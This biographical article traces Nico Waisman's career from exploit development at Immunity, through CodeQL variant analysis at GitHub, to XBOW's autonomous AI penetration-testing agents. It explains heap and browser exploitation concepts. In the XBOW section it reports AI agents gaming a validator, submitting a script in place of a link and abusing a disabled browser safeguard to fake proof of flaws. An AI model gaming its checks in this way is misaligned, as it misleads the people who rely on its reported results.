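# Nico Waisman: from exploit development at Immunity to head of security at XBOW

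## Exploit development at Immunity

Nicolas "Nico" Waisman is an Argentine computer security researcher. Since 2024 he has led security at XBOW, a company whose AI agents test software by breaking into it. According to SC Media's speaker biography, *Nico Waisman*, he previously worked at Immunity, Cyxtera, Semmle, GitHub and Lyft. Immunity was a Miami firm that sold attack tools and services, and Cyxtera was the data-centre company that bought it. Semmle made a tool for searching source code, and GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software. At Lyft, the ride-hailing company, Waisman moved from attack to defence. He stayed at Immunity far longer than at any of the others.

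A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain control or access. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work, and this was Waisman's job. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. In a penetration test, a customer authorises an attack on its own systems within an agreed scope and receives a report on what the testers could break. People in the industry call all such authorised attacks "offensive security".

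### The company and its tools

Dave Aitel founded Immunity in 2002, after six years at the US National Security Agency and time at the consultancy @stake, according to InfoconDB's *Dave Aitel*. The firm was still small when Aitel sold it. In an interview for CyberScoop's *Cyxtera Technologies to acquire offensive cyber firm Immunity*, he said it was self-funded and had a team of 35.

Immunity's best-known product was CANVAS, a toolkit of ready-made exploits that customers could run against their own or their clients' machines. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, likened it to Metasploit, a popular toolkit of the same kind. Immunity's product page, *CANVAS*, advertised more than 800 exploits, monthly updates, the full source code and a promise that staff tested every exploit before release. This testing mattered to customers because penetration testers work on live systems, and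 a faulty exploit may crash the server it was meant to open. In 2005, a course biography on the site of SecWest, a conference organiser, called Waisman "one of the driving forces" behind CANVAS and described his recent work as reliable heap exploitation on Windows.

Immunity released Immunity Debugger in August 2007. A debugger lets a person halt a running program and inspect its memory, which is how exploit writers spend most of their working day. In *Immunity Debugger is now released*, Waisman (2007) told the Bugtraq mailing list that the firm had spent almost a year developing the tool and using it in-house. It was meant to combine the speed of typed commands with the overview of a graphical display. The program was free, funded by job advertisements from companies hiring penetration testers.

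Immunity claimed that the debugger would halve exploit development time. eWeek's *Immunity Demos Automatic Exploit Tool* reported the figure without any supporting measurement, so it is best read as a sales claim. In the same article, Dave Marcus of the antivirus company McAfee objected that he expected "more zero days" if bugs became easier to find and exploit. Aitel answered that every company should look for zero-days in the software it uses, and that refusing to do so was burying one's head in the sand. Neither man had data, and both assumed the tool would work.

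Immunity also ran training courses. Aitel's *Immunity Training Opportunity* advertised a four-day Windows course in Miami Beach in 2005 for $4,000 per student, and promised to teach students both to write exploits and to make them reliable. Aitel (2009) advertised a class on heap overflows as the one Immunity used to train its own exploit writers. By the end of 2010 Waisman was teaching the heap class, the firm's most advanced, according to the biography that accompanied Waisman's *Aleatory Persistent Threat* (2010) at Kiwicon, a New Zealand conference.

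Sources disagree on when Waisman joined Immunity. That biography gives February 2004, as does the one printed with Waisman and Soler's *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC's* (2018). But Immunity's own list of talks, *Technical Papers & Presentations*, includes one he gave on Linux heap overflows on 1 March 2003, eleven months earlier. A first-person career profile reproduced in The Network Search's *Nico Waisman* gives 2003 as his start date and sixteen years as his time at the firm. He may have given the talk before he was an employee, or the list may have the wrong date. February 2004 is more precise and is the date he used in public, but 2003 remains possible.

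It is unclear when Immunity's Buenos Aires office opened. Waisman (2012) wrote *Ekoparty 2012* from there in September of that year, advertising two exploitation courses at Ekoparty, the Argentine hacker conference, and saying that Immunity was hiring. By his count, the firm's booth at the conference, a couch and a keg of home-brewed beer, was in its fourth or fifth year, which would mean Immunity had been there since about 2008. The dates of his vice-presidency for the region are also unclear. The career profile gives 2009 to 2019, but the 2010 biography does not mention the title. The strongest evidence is the 2018 Ekoparty programme for Soler and Waisman's *The Unbearable Lightness of BMCs* (2018), which described him as a vice-president in charge of the South American offices.

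### The heap and its protections

Nobody can fix in advance how much memory a running program will need. A browser, for example, needs room for every button and picture on whatever page it opens. Programs take blocks of memory from a region called the heap and return them when they have finished. A component called the heap manager tracks which blocks are free. On older systems, it stored its records beside the program's own data, and each free block held the addresses of the free blocks before and after it in a chain.

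A heap overflow happens when a program writes more into a block of memory than it can hold. The excess spills into the neighbouring block and may overwrite the heap manager's records. Around 2000, attackers learned to forge the two addresses in those records that link a block into a chain. When the manager next removed that block from the chain, it would write a value to a location, both chosen by the attacker. One such write was often enough to take control of the program.

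Microsoft's *Preventing the exploitation of user mode heap corruption vulnerabilities* (2009) sorts the defences that followed into two groups. The first protects the records. From a 2004 update of Windows XP onward, the manager checked that a block's neighbours in the chain pointed back to it before removing it, and it stamped each block with a random value that an overflow would probably corrupt. The second makes the heap unpredictable. Windows Vista started each heap at an address chosen at random from 32 possible positions (five bits of randomness), so an exploit that depended on one fixed heap address would work about 3% of the time. Otherwise the program would most likely crash, often leaving the attacker no second attempt. Exploits became unreliable, in that the same attack on the same software could succeed on one machine and fail on the next.

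Waisman gave his Linux talk in 2003, in the last months before such checks. That December, Stefan Esser proposed the same test of the chain for Linux, as the hacker magazine Phrack later recounted, and the early techniques stopped working once the standard Linux library adopted it.

The Windows talk, "Understanding and Bypassing Windows Heap Protection", came in July 2007, when the old trick no longer worked on Windows either. That October, Waisman explained the thinking behind this work in a short post signed with a nickname, *Vista Heap, Controlling the Determinism* (nicowow, 2007). Waisman wrote that heap overflows had always really been about "controlling the determinism", not the forged addresses. An exploit writer who learns how the heap manager hands out blocks and how the target program asks for them can provoke requests in an order that puts the overflowing block next to something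 worth overwriting in the program's own data. The exploit can then leave the manager's newly protected records alone. Waisman even thought Vista had made this easier, because its new Low Fragmentation Heap served blocks of equal size from one large bucket. An attacker who matched the size of the target block therefore had to predict the layout of a much smaller space.

Microsoft counted that same heap among its improvements, but its survey of attack techniques partly supports Waisman. The survey cites the 2007 talk for two kinds of attack. Microsoft judged attacks on the lists of free blocks infeasible on Vista, but considered corruption of an application's own data still feasible, with varying difficulty. McDonald and Valasek (2009), two researchers at IBM, had reached a similar view that summer. They wrote in *Practical Windows XP/2003 Heap Exploitation* that the era of straightforward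 heap exploitation was over and that attackers now needed an approach fitted to each application. They listed Waisman's papers among the prior work on determinism and praised the heap code in Immunity's debugger for its "hard-won knowledge".

### "Aleatory Persistent Threat"

By 2010 attackers had shifted their attention from servers to browsers. In January, news broke that intruders from China had broken into Google through an unknown flaw in Internet Explorer. McAfee called the attack Operation Aurora, and Chappell recounts with some irritation in *Operation Aurora* that one of the company's executives announced a new reality of "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient intruders, usually backed by a state. In his talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 28 July, Waisman replaced "advanced" with "aleatory", which means dependent on chance and comes from the Latin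 for dice. He argued that some of these feared attackers were relying on luck.

His main example was a different Internet Explorer zero-day, known as IE Peers, which attackers were already using against real users. It was a use-after-free bug, meaning that the program returned a block of memory to the heap and then kept using it. Browsers try to prevent this by counting how many parts of the program still refer to each object and freeing the object only when the count reaches zero. If code gives up a reference it never took, the count ends up too low and the browser frees the object while other code still depends on it. In IE Peers, the bug was in a feature that let a web page save data between visits. To save a value, the browser converted it to text and put the result in the variable the value had come from, and clearing that variable released the object inside.

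A freed block of memory goes to the next request of a suitable size. Objects in Internet Explorer began with the address of a table of their functions. An attacker who gets chosen data into the freed block therefore controls the address the browser will read there, and so the code it will run.

The attackers freed the object and made the browser use it again, but did not try to control what filled the freed block in between. They relied on heap spraying, which fills large areas of memory with copies of the attack code in the hope that a stray jump will land on one. In *Aleatory Persistent Threat*, Waisman found two accidents that could still make the attack work. Unrelated data might land in the freed block and happen to form an address in the sprayed region. Or the heap manager might store its own records in the block, overwriting part of the old address and leaving one that pointed to the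 sprayed region. He called the method "pray after free" and compared it to going to war with a Russian roulette gun.

Waisman's method takes more preparation. The exploit writer first works out exactly which object the browser frees and how large it is, then finds something a web page can legitimately do that makes the browser request a block of the same size and fill it with data the page controls from the first byte. Ordinary text strings would not work, because Internet Explorer stored their length at the front, where the address had to go. Waisman searched for substitutes systematically by setting every property of a page element in turn and logging the memory each one requested. Using a suitable property, the exploit writer frees the object, fills the gap and only then lets the browser use the freed object. Spraying is now useful because the attacker decides where the jump goes. A harder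 variant fills the gap with another genuine browser object of the same size, so that the browser calls the wrong function on it, which may leak or alter the contents of memory.

The talk's conclusion ends on the line "Exploits > Bugs". Behind the slogan is an argument about how attackers lose their zero-days. Intrusion detectors and decoy machines catch some, but so do crashes, because a browser that keeps falling over on one web page invites somebody to find out why. The maker then fixes the flaw and the bug is worth little to anyone. On this view a reliable exploit protects the investment in the bug, and a bug without one is a wasting asset. (XBOW's later insistence on proven exploits is a near relation.)

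Parts of Waisman's argument were less rigorous than his engineering. He gave no success rates, either for the attack he mocked or for his replacement. He was also inconsistent about whom he was mocking. In the abstract in InfoconDB's *Aleatory Persistent Threat* (2010), he blamed botnet authors, people who run networks of hijacked computers, but in the slides he blamed "the Chinese". On one slide he said memory corruption bugs were dying, except for use-after-free bugs in browsers. Meer (2010) counted memory corruption bugs in a public database for *Memory Corruption Attacks, The (almost) Complete History*, a paper for the same conference, and found that their share of all reported flaws was still rising after a dip between 2002 and 2006.

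The best outside test came three years later, when the security firm Trail of Bits studied an exploit for another Internet Explorer use-after-free. Attackers had planted it on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. For *Writing Exploits with the Elderwood Kit (Part 2)* (2013), the firm built an ideal target machine and found that the exploit succeeded 60% of the time. The attackers did try to refill the freed block, but they assumed that their twenty-first attempt would always land in it. The code that triggered the bug looked like pasted output from a fuzzer, a program that finds flaws by feeding software random input. The attackers closely matched Waisman's description of people who could find bugs by machine but were poor at turning them into exploits.

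It also shows that Waisman's ranking is too strong as a general rule about attackers. The group kept using the same kit, and Trail of Bits concluded that the group needed neither sound engineering nor a highly reliable exploit to reach its goals. An attacker who booby-traps a website can still succeed when the exploit fails on four visitors in ten. The ranking holds up much better for Immunity's customers, who had one agreed target and a client watching.

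### Server controllers and the sale to Cyxtera

In August 2018 Waisman returned to Black Hat with Matias Soler, who had been at Immunity since 2009, to speak about baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A BMC is a small separate computer inside a server that lets administrators monitor the server's temperature and fans, restart it and operate it remotely. Because administrators usually keep BMCs on a separate network, many people thought flaws in them hardly mattered.

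In *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, Soler and Waisman (2018) described three flaws in an older HP controller and one in a Dell model, none of which required a password to exploit. The HP flaws came from failures to check the length of incoming data, a very old kind of mistake. The Dell flaw let a stranger change settings that determine which code a program loads at startup. Combined with a second weakness that let anyone store a file on the device, it gave the attacker full control. HP had issued its fix in January 2018 and Dell in March, so none of the flaws was a zero-day by the time of the talk.

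The findings that still apply after patching concern movement between servers and their BMCs. An intruder with administrator rights on a server could take over its BMC without a password, even if the BMC was fully patched, and so reach the management network. An intruder on that network who controlled a BMC could take over its server. A backdoor hidden in the BMC could also survive firmware updates and stay reachable with the server switched off. The separate network was therefore a much weaker barrier than its owners supposed. The speakers advertised "100% reliable" exploits, a clear contrast with 2010. The Dell exploit did not require guessing the layout of memory, but the printed demonstrations of the HP flaws only crash the controller.

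Cyxtera, a Miami company with 57 data centres, announced on 8 January 2018 that it would buy Immunity. The press release, which SecurityInfoWatch published as *Cyxtera to acquire Immunity Inc* (2018), named Aitel, Waisman and Bas Alberts as Immunity's leaders. Cyxtera (2018) reported the deal complete on 11 June. The parties did not disclose the price.

Waisman's biography at SC Media describes him as "one of the driving forces" in the acquisition. No source contradicts this, and as one of Immunity's three leaders he would probably have been involved in the sale. Aitel, however, told CyberScoop that he was convinced to sign because he had known Cyxtera's chief executive and its head of cybersecurity for most of a decade. The article doesn't mention Waisman, so the claim about his role rests on his own biography. Cyxtera is also listed among his employers, but he was still appearing as an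 Immunity vice-president that September, three months after the sale closed. According to the career profile, he left for Semmle in 2019.

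## Open-source security at Semmle and GitHub, and the Lyft years

Semmle looked for vulnerabilities in source code rather than by attacking finished programs. Oege de Moor, then a professor of computer science at Oxford, founded the company with colleagues in 2006 to build on his group's research. By 2019 it had 81 employees, and its customers included Google, Microsoft and NASA, according to the University of Oxford's *Improving Software Security via Variant Analysis*. Oxford wrote that account for a national assessment of the benefits of university research, so it had reason to present Semmle favorably. Semmle's own researchers had found serious flaws in Apache Struts, a widely used framework for web applications. The credit agency Equifax had suffered a very costly breach in 2017 after failing to patch a similar flaw in it.

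Waisman had joined Semmle by the end of August 2019, when he was using its tool to look for bugs in Linux. His title there is less certain. SC Media lists Semmle among the firms where he held "security leadership roles", while de Moor, in Sequoia Capital's *XBOW CEO and GitHub Copilot Creator Oege de Moor*, remembered him as one of its star researchers. By October, after GitHub had bought Semmle, reporters were calling him a principal security engineer or principal security researcher at GitHub.

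### Querying code as data

Semmle's engine, now called CodeQL, turns source code into a relational database, with records of things like functions and the calls between them. A researcher can then write a query for places where a program copies more data than it has room for. A text search would return every place where the program copies data, without picking out the unsafe ones. The query language descends from Datalog, a deliberately limited logic language. The researcher describes what a match looks like, and the engine determines how to find it.

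Semmle used this mainly for variant analysis, which means taking a known bug and searching other code for the same mistake. Programmers repeat their errors and copy one another's code, so similar bugs often exist elsewhere. Fixing only the reported bug can increase the risk from the others, because attackers can learn from the published fix what to look for.

Suppose a photo program has room for a caption of 100 characters, and each picture file states how long its own caption is:

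```
n = read_length(file)
copy(caption, file, n)
```

Anyone can make a file that claims a caption of 5,000 characters, and the copy will then overflow. Somebody reports this and the maintainers add a check. But the same program also plays music, and another programmer wrote this part:

```
size = read_length(file)
total = size + 1
copy(title, file, total)
```

A text search for the faulty lines would miss this, because the names are different and there is an extra step in the middle. A variant query describes the mistake, so it finds every number that comes out of `read_length` and ends up as the length in a call to `copy`. Researchers call the starting point the source and the end point the sink, and the engine follows the value from one to the other through any renaming or arithmetic. Some of the candidates it finds will be harmless, perhaps because the program checks the number along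 the path, so a person still has to read them.

Waisman described a real search of this kind in GitHub Security Lab's *Anatomy of a coffee bean*. On 28 August 2019 he came across three newly published flaws in the Linux driver for Marvell's Wi-Fi chips. Wi-Fi devices exchange short management messages made up of labelled fields, each of which includes its own length. In the code Waisman examined, the driver copied as much data as the field's length specified, without checking that it would fit. An attacker within radio range could therefore overflow the heap without a password or any action by the victim.

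His first query, which connected the function that fetches such a field to the length used in a copy, found nothing of interest. He then asked CodeQL for every function with a name ending in "_ie", short for "information element", the Wi-Fi standard's term for a field. After some hours of reading how Linux used those functions, he ran the same query with one of them as its source instead and found two new flaws, listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2019-16746 and CVE-2019-17133. In one of them, Linux copied a network name of whatever length the message claimed into a 32-byte space. Waisman reported his findings to the Linux security team on 30 August, and the team posted fixes on 20 September and 4 October.

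Waisman took two days to go from reading about one bug to reporting similar ones, which was quick, particularly for someone who called himself far from an expert on the Linux kernel. The engine did the tracing, but he had to guess which others behaved like the original function, and his first guess was wrong.

At BlueHat Seattle 2019, a Microsoft security conference, Waisman described how over three months the team had triaged all open-source CVEs and then looked for missed variants of a subset. His examples included U-Boot, a program that starts up many Linux devices. In *Remote code execution vulnerabilities in U-Boot's NFS and other IP parsing code*, three other Semmle researchers, Serna, Avgustinov and Backhouse (2019), had reported discovering 13 vulnerabilities in U-Boot that could potentially let an attacker run code over a network.

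### GitHub Security Lab

GitHub announced on 18 September 2019 that it was buying Semmle (GitHub, 2019). Semmle's method of searching code could be applied to the enormous amount of code that GitHub hosted. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary since 2018, did not disclose the price, but the data company PitchBook put it at $410 million.

On 14 November GitHub launched its Security Lab, with Semmle's researchers as the core of the team. GitHub (2019) committed the Lab to looking full-time for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects and to helping outsiders do the same. GitHub also made CodeQL free to use on open-source code. Twelve companies, including Intel, Microsoft and Mozilla, promised to contribute time and expertise. GitHub argued that the work should be shared because, by its figures, developers outnumbered security professionals 500 to one and the JavaScript language alone had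 more than a million open-source packages.

The announcement also said that a query could find all variants of a mistake, "eradicating a whole class of vulnerabilities forever". This is doubtful, because a query finds only the variants its writer has thought to describe. In Waisman's breakfast search, his first query described the mistake correctly but started from the wrong function, and it missed both of the flaws he later found.

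The Lab's bug bounty followed from the same idea. Most bounty programmes pay outsiders for individual vulnerabilities, but the Lab paid them for new CodeQL queries, which GitHub could then run across other projects. GitHub (2020) reported that the programme paid more than $100,000 to over 20 contributors in its first year.

GitHub credited the team with more than 100 CVEs at launch. It had given the same figure for Semmle two months earlier, so the Lab inherited most of that record. The count reached 129 by mid-2020 and 194 by December, out of more than 400 reported issues. These totals cover the whole team, not Waisman alone. They also include bugs the researchers found by reading code or fuzzing, so they do not measure how well variant analysis worked.

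### The Realtek Wi-Fi flaw

Waisman's best-known find of this period was CVE-2019-17666, a flaw in the Linux driver for Realtek Wi-Fi chips. SiliconANGLE's *Long-unnoticed Linux vulnerability may enable hackers to attack devices over Wi-Fi* (2019) reports that he found it by accident while inspecting the driver's code for Wi-Fi Direct, which lets two devices connect without a router.

Devices using Wi-Fi Direct can save power by switching off their radios for short periods. They warn each other with a message called a Notice of Absence, which lists the periods in entries of 13 bytes each. The driver subtracted two bytes from the length of the notice and divided by 13 to get the number of entries, so a notice of 132 bytes would contain ten. Abbott (2019), in *[PATCH] rtlwifi*, explained that the driver checked whether the length was compatible, but not whether it had room to store all the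 entries. A notice with too many entries therefore ran past the space and into neighbouring kernel memory. The check was missing from two functions in the same file, and Abbott's patch added it to both.

Accounts differ on the bug's age. Waisman wrote on Twitter that it had existed for at least four years, which Threatpost (2019) reported as four years. Naked Security's *How the Linux kernel balances the risks of public bug disclosure* (2019) dated it to 2013, and SiliconANGLE also called it six years old. Six years is probably right, and is compatible with Waisman's figure if he was giving a minimum.

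It is harder to establish how dangerous the flaw was. Waisman told Threatpost that an attacker within radio range could crash a machine, or take it over "if a proper exploit is written (which is not trivial)". In October he was working on a demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE. A month later Naked Security reported that he had not produced exploit code, and LinuxReviews likewise reported no known exploit in *Kernel 5.3.9 And Other Stable Series Linux Kernels Are Released*. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-17666*, an attack works only if the device is configured to accept Wi-Fi Direct connections. The US government's vulnerability database rated the flaw 8.8 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, assuming that an attacker could read and alter data at will. Red Hat rated it 6.3, treating it mainly as a way to crash the machine. Nobody had publicly shown more than the overflow itself,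 so the flaw was still only a bug by the standard of Waisman's 2010 slogan, "Exploits > Bugs".

The way the flaw became public caused some argument. Waisman reported it privately to the Linux security team on Tuesday 15 October 2019, a day after finding it. On Wednesday Abbott, who worked at Red Hat, posted a proposed fix to a public mailing list, noting that it was "compile tested only". On Thursday Waisman announced the flaw on Twitter. Linux 5.3.9, a stable version containing the fix, did not appear until 6 November, almost three weeks later.

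Waisman told Naked Security in his defence that the mailing list had already disclosed the flaw to anyone watching it, and that announcing it more widely at least let users protect themselves by turning off their Wi-Fi. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, answered that developers can keep work on a serious flaw private until a fix is ready, and often do. But every fix has to become public eventually, and Linux takes in hundreds of them each week.

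That volume gives some protection when a fix looks like all the others, but Abbott's stood out because the message named the missing check and mentioned that the report had come through the security list. A capable attacker who followed the list would have learned little more from Waisman's tweet. Waisman had a reasonable case for posting it, but the tweet also informed attackers who did not follow the list, and many users would have found the precaution it offered impractical.

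### Fixing copies of one bug

In 2020 the Lab tried to repair many variants of one flaw at once. Ilja Van Sprundel of the security firm IOActive had discovered the flaw, CVE-2020-8597, in pppd, a program that manages a type of network connection dating from the days of dial-up modems. Vijay Sarvepalli of CERT, which coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, asked the Lab for help because thousands of projects on GitHub contained the same faulty code. Waisman wrote GitHub's post about the work.

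The error was in a length check that could never trigger. When one machine identifies itself to another, it sends a message containing a value followed by its name. The receiving program has a fixed amount of room for the name and should shorten one that is too long, a case that the programmer's comment above the check described as "Not so likely to happen." Suppose there is room for 256 bytes, and a 1,000-byte message contains a 16-byte value. The name takes up the remaining 984 bytes, so the program should have compared 984 with 256. Instead, it checked whether 16 was at least 1,000 plus 256. Earlier code had already made sure that the value was shorter than the message, so this condition was always false and the program never shortened the name.

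This search hardly needed CodeQL because many projects had copied the code unchanged. According to GitHub Security Lab, one of Waisman's colleagues collected candidates with GitHub's ordinary code search and removed the duplicates. He adapted a script by Jonathan Leitschuh, an outside contributor whose bot had opened more than 1,700 pull requests to fix a different flaw. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept with a few clicks. The team was wary of sending so many unrequested messages, but the flaw was already public and attackers could potentially exploit it remotely.

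The Lab sent the fix to 1,964 projects, and 45 of them (about 2%) accepted it within 72 hours. Three days is a short time for volunteers to respond, and the affected projects included robot-football software and entire copies of Android, some of which may have had no active maintainer. Even so, the figure shows that the difficulty lay in getting projects to accept the fix, since finding the copies and writing the correction could be automated.

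### Head of security at Lyft

By March 2021 Waisman had left GitHub to run security and privacy at Lyft. Security Conversations' podcast interview *Nico Waisman, Head of Privacy & Security, Lyft* (2021) introduced the job as his move to defence after 20 years in offensive security. He later became Lyft's chief information security officer. According to SC Media's biography, he led the information security and privacy programme, which covered customers' personal information as well as the company's own systems. His years at Lyft left a much smaller public technical record than his earlier jobs, in which he published exploits and advisories.

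In April 2023, Lyft's new chief executive, David Risher, told employees to come into the office at least three days a week from that autumn. Waisman lived in Florida, and the company decided that its CISO had to be based at its San Francisco headquarters. He announced on LinkedIn that he had chosen not to move back there and was looking for his own successor (The Stack, 2023). He stayed at Lyft until the end of the year to help with the handover, and planned to take a month or two off before looking for something new.

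Waisman's next job came through de Moor, whom he knew from Semmle. De Moor had also moved to GitHub with the sale and had started Copilot, GitHub's AI programming assistant. He told Sequoia Capital that it had embarrassed him even at the time that Semmle's tool found potential vulnerabilities automatically but researchers still had to work out the exploits by hand. When de Moor set out to automate that step with AI, Waisman joined him.

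## Leading security at XBOW

De Moor founded XBOW in January 2024, just as Waisman was leaving Lyft. In *From HackerOne’s leaderboard to the NYSE Floor*, Waisman (2025) recalled the call that recruited him: "Let's build a platform that can make security testing fully autonomous." He accepted immediately.

XBOW (2026) says Waisman joined at "the outset", assembled a team of experienced human hackers to train its system, and helped work out how to run it safely on customers' live systems. The training work was close to what he had done at Immunity, where he taught people to write exploits.

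His title has changed twice. In mid-2025 he was head of security, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, and that November XBOW (2025) called him chief security officer. By March 2026 he was chief information security officer (CISO), the title he had held at Lyft. XBOW's *Leadership* listed him as CISO in June, as did its summer podcast announcement, *A Conversation with Nico Waisman*. In early December XBOW was featuring a webinar by him and de Moor on the year ahead, so he was almost certainly still CISO in late 2026.

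XBOW sells automated penetration tests of web applications. A customer names the target, may supply login details, and receives a list of flaws with evidence that each one can be exploited. In SiliconANGLE's *Offensive security is entering a full-fledged ‘chaos phase’* (2026), an interview that XBOW sponsored, Waisman said customers could also see every action the system took and the reasoning behind it, whereas human testers hand over only a report. XBOW launched publicly in July 2024 and put the product on general sale in June 2025. In November 2025 it added a test that customers could order online, promising results in days. For a few weeks, it offered this test free if it found no proven vulnerability.

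Investors have funded XBOW's rapid growth. Sequoia Capital led a $20 million round in July 2024, and *Taking the Top Hacker in the US to New Heights* (de Moor, 2025) announced another $75 million the following June. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous Offensive Security Firm XBOW Raises $120M at $1B+ Valuation* reports that a March 2026 round valued the company at over $1 billion and brought its total funding to $237 million. Samsung, Nvidia and others invested $35 million more that spring, according to Foley & Lardner's *Foley Represents Samsung Ventures as Investor in $35 Million Series C Funding* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from XBOW, which had products to sell and money to raise when it published its results.

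### How the system works

A person chooses the target in a customer's test, but HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems, has hundreds of thousands of possible targets, so XBOW automated part of the choice. In XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published in June 2025, Waisman explained that language models read each company's rules about what outsiders may attack, and staff did some of the sorting by hand. This sometimes went wrong, and one company that did not allow automatic scanners removed XBOW from its programme. Software then looked for each target's other web addresses and scored them on features such as login forms, firewalls and the technology behind the site. It also compared text and screenshots to group near-identical copies of a site, because a flaw in one copy would probably exist in the others.

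AI agents then attack the chosen sites. Each agent is a language model that can run tools, read the results and choose its next step. XBOW runs many agents at once and uses coordinating software meant to stop them from interfering with one another or deleting a customer's data. De Moor told CyberScoop that each task has a time limit, and that when a task takes more than 100 attempts, engineers treat that as a sign that the system needs adjusting.

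The agents' reports are not reliable enough to send to anyone. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an AI researcher at XBOW, described an agent that reported reading a server's password file. Because of a misplaced quotation mark, it had read the one on its own machine. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at Black Hat, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained why even rare mistakes like this are a serious problem. Suppose that one in every 10,000 places an agent examines contains a real flaw, and that the agent judges 99% of places correctly. Among a million places there are 100 real flaws, and the agent finds 99 of them. It also raises false alarms at 1% of the other 999,900 places, or 9,999 in all, so only about one in a hundred of its reports is genuine.

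XBOW uses a validator, a separate check that confirms a reported vulnerability is real. The agent has to supply evidence, and in most cases a program without AI tests it.

Cross-site scripting shows how this works. Many websites repeat text that a visitor has typed. For example, a search page might display "Results for shoes". If the site does not neutralise the text first, an attacker can replace "shoes" with a small program, or script, and send somebody the resulting link. The victim's browser runs the script as if it came from the site, which may let the attacker read private data or act in the victim's name.

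An agent that reports such a flaw must submit a link. The validator opens it in a headless browser and checks for a harmless sign that the injected script ran, such as a message box with agreed text. It also confirms that the message came from the target site. If no message appears, XBOW does not count the finding, however convincing the agent's explanation.

The agents have fooled this check. Dolan-Gavitt's team once forgot to restrict which kinds of link it accepted, and an agent submitted a "link" that was actually a script. The browser ran the script and displayed the message without any flaw in the target. Another agent exploited the team's decision to switch off a browser safeguard. Validators that rely on a planted secret are harder to cheat. XBOW hides a long random string where an intruder should not be able to reach it, such as in a private file on the server, and an agent that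 returns the string must have got in. This requires the cooperation of the target's owner, which is possible in a customer's test but not when attacking strangers' websites on HackerOne.

Even finding a planted secret does not always prove a flaw, because some software is supposed to let its users read every file. Dolan-Gavitt also named a larger gap, flaws in business logic, which let someone misuse a feature that works as programmed, for example by approving their own expenses. A program cannot easily confirm such a flaw unless it is told what the company meant to allow. XBOW did find one flaw of this general kind when an agent got past the access rules in Redmine, a project management system, but people had first planted the secrets by hand.

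The talk's title promised zero false positives, but de Moor told CyberScoop that the rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

### The HackerOne campaign

XBOW first tested its agents on exercises, commissioning 104 new ones from testing firms and hiring five professional testers to attempt them over 40 hours. According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the most experienced tester, Federico Muttis, solved 85% and the next best 59%. XBOW's system also solved 85%, in 28 minutes, although Muttis did better on the hardest exercises. The sample was small and XBOW ran the contest itself, but each exercise required capturing a hidden string, which left little room for generous marking. That September, Waisman announced on XBOW's blog that anyone could use the exercises.

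The agents moved on to open-source web applications, with access to their source code. By August 2025 XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities in them and had about 650 more issues waiting. Just over half of the reported vulnerabilities were cross-site scripting. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them reports. Waisman's team at GitHub had a similar problem in 2020, when few projects accepted its ready-made fix.

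HackerOne was a harder test because the agents had no source code and the companies they attacked judged the reports. In June 2025, XBOW announced that it had reached first place in the platform's US ranking. In August, Waisman announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that it had ranked first worldwide for the second quarter.

Waisman later wrote that the team had expected to need a year to prove the idea and that the agents reached the top "within five months". XBOW's November 2025 press release also gave the time as "just under 5 months" and dated the worldwide result to June. June 2025 was about seventeen months after the company's founding and eleven months after its public launch. The five-month figure is correct only if counted from around January 2025. The HackerOne campaign may have begun then, since XBOW was still publishing its open-source finds in late December. Even so, comparing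 five months on one platform with a year for the whole idea makes the progress look faster than it was.

Waisman's June post said XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gave these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---:|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
| New | 33 | Nobody had assessed the report yet |
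| Pending | 125 | The company was still reviewing the report |
| Duplicate | 208 | The company already had a report of the same flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The company saw nothing it needed to act on |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not qualify; XBOW withdrew most of these itself |

The outcomes add up to 1,044, slightly short of the stated total. Companies had accepted 433 of these reports (the first two rows) as new and valid, or 41%. Leaving out the 158 still awaiting a decision raises the share to 49%. Duplicates are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first, and counting them as correct raises it to 72%.

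These figures do not fit the statement in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real security issue. Companies had marked 209 reports as informative, and XBOW had withdrawn most of the 36 listed as not applicable. Waisman explained that many of the informative reports were excluded by particular rules, such as a policy against accepting flaws in other firms' software, so a rejected report was not necessarily mistaken. But the companies had still not confirmed those reports. The numbers are good for an automated system attacking unfamiliar websites, and the post would have been more persuasive without the exaggeration.

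Waisman counted 54 critical vulnerabilities, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low over the previous 90 days, and said the companies had assigned these ratings. Of these 885, a third were high or critical. The total must include reports that were not accepted, because even if every undecided report and every duplicate counted, at least 70 would have to come from the reports listed as informative or not applicable. The ratings are therefore only a rough guide to XBOW's submissions, and are less reliable as a measure of the flaws it proved.

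The post also said XBOW "requires no human input". But people had helped sort the targets, and Waisman's security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. De Moor likewise described human work at the beginning and the end. The claim is fair if it refers only to the attack itself, from receiving a web address to producing an exploit, but it does not describe the whole campaign that won first place. The published figures also do not separate the agents' accuracy from that of the people who checked their reports.

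### Easy bugs and hard ones

Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW resembled hackers who make a living from many small bugs. The platform rates the impact of bugs from 1 to 50, and XBOW's score of around 17 reflected mostly low- and medium-severity bugs. Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, called the finds "surface material". De Moor disagreed and promised harder examples.

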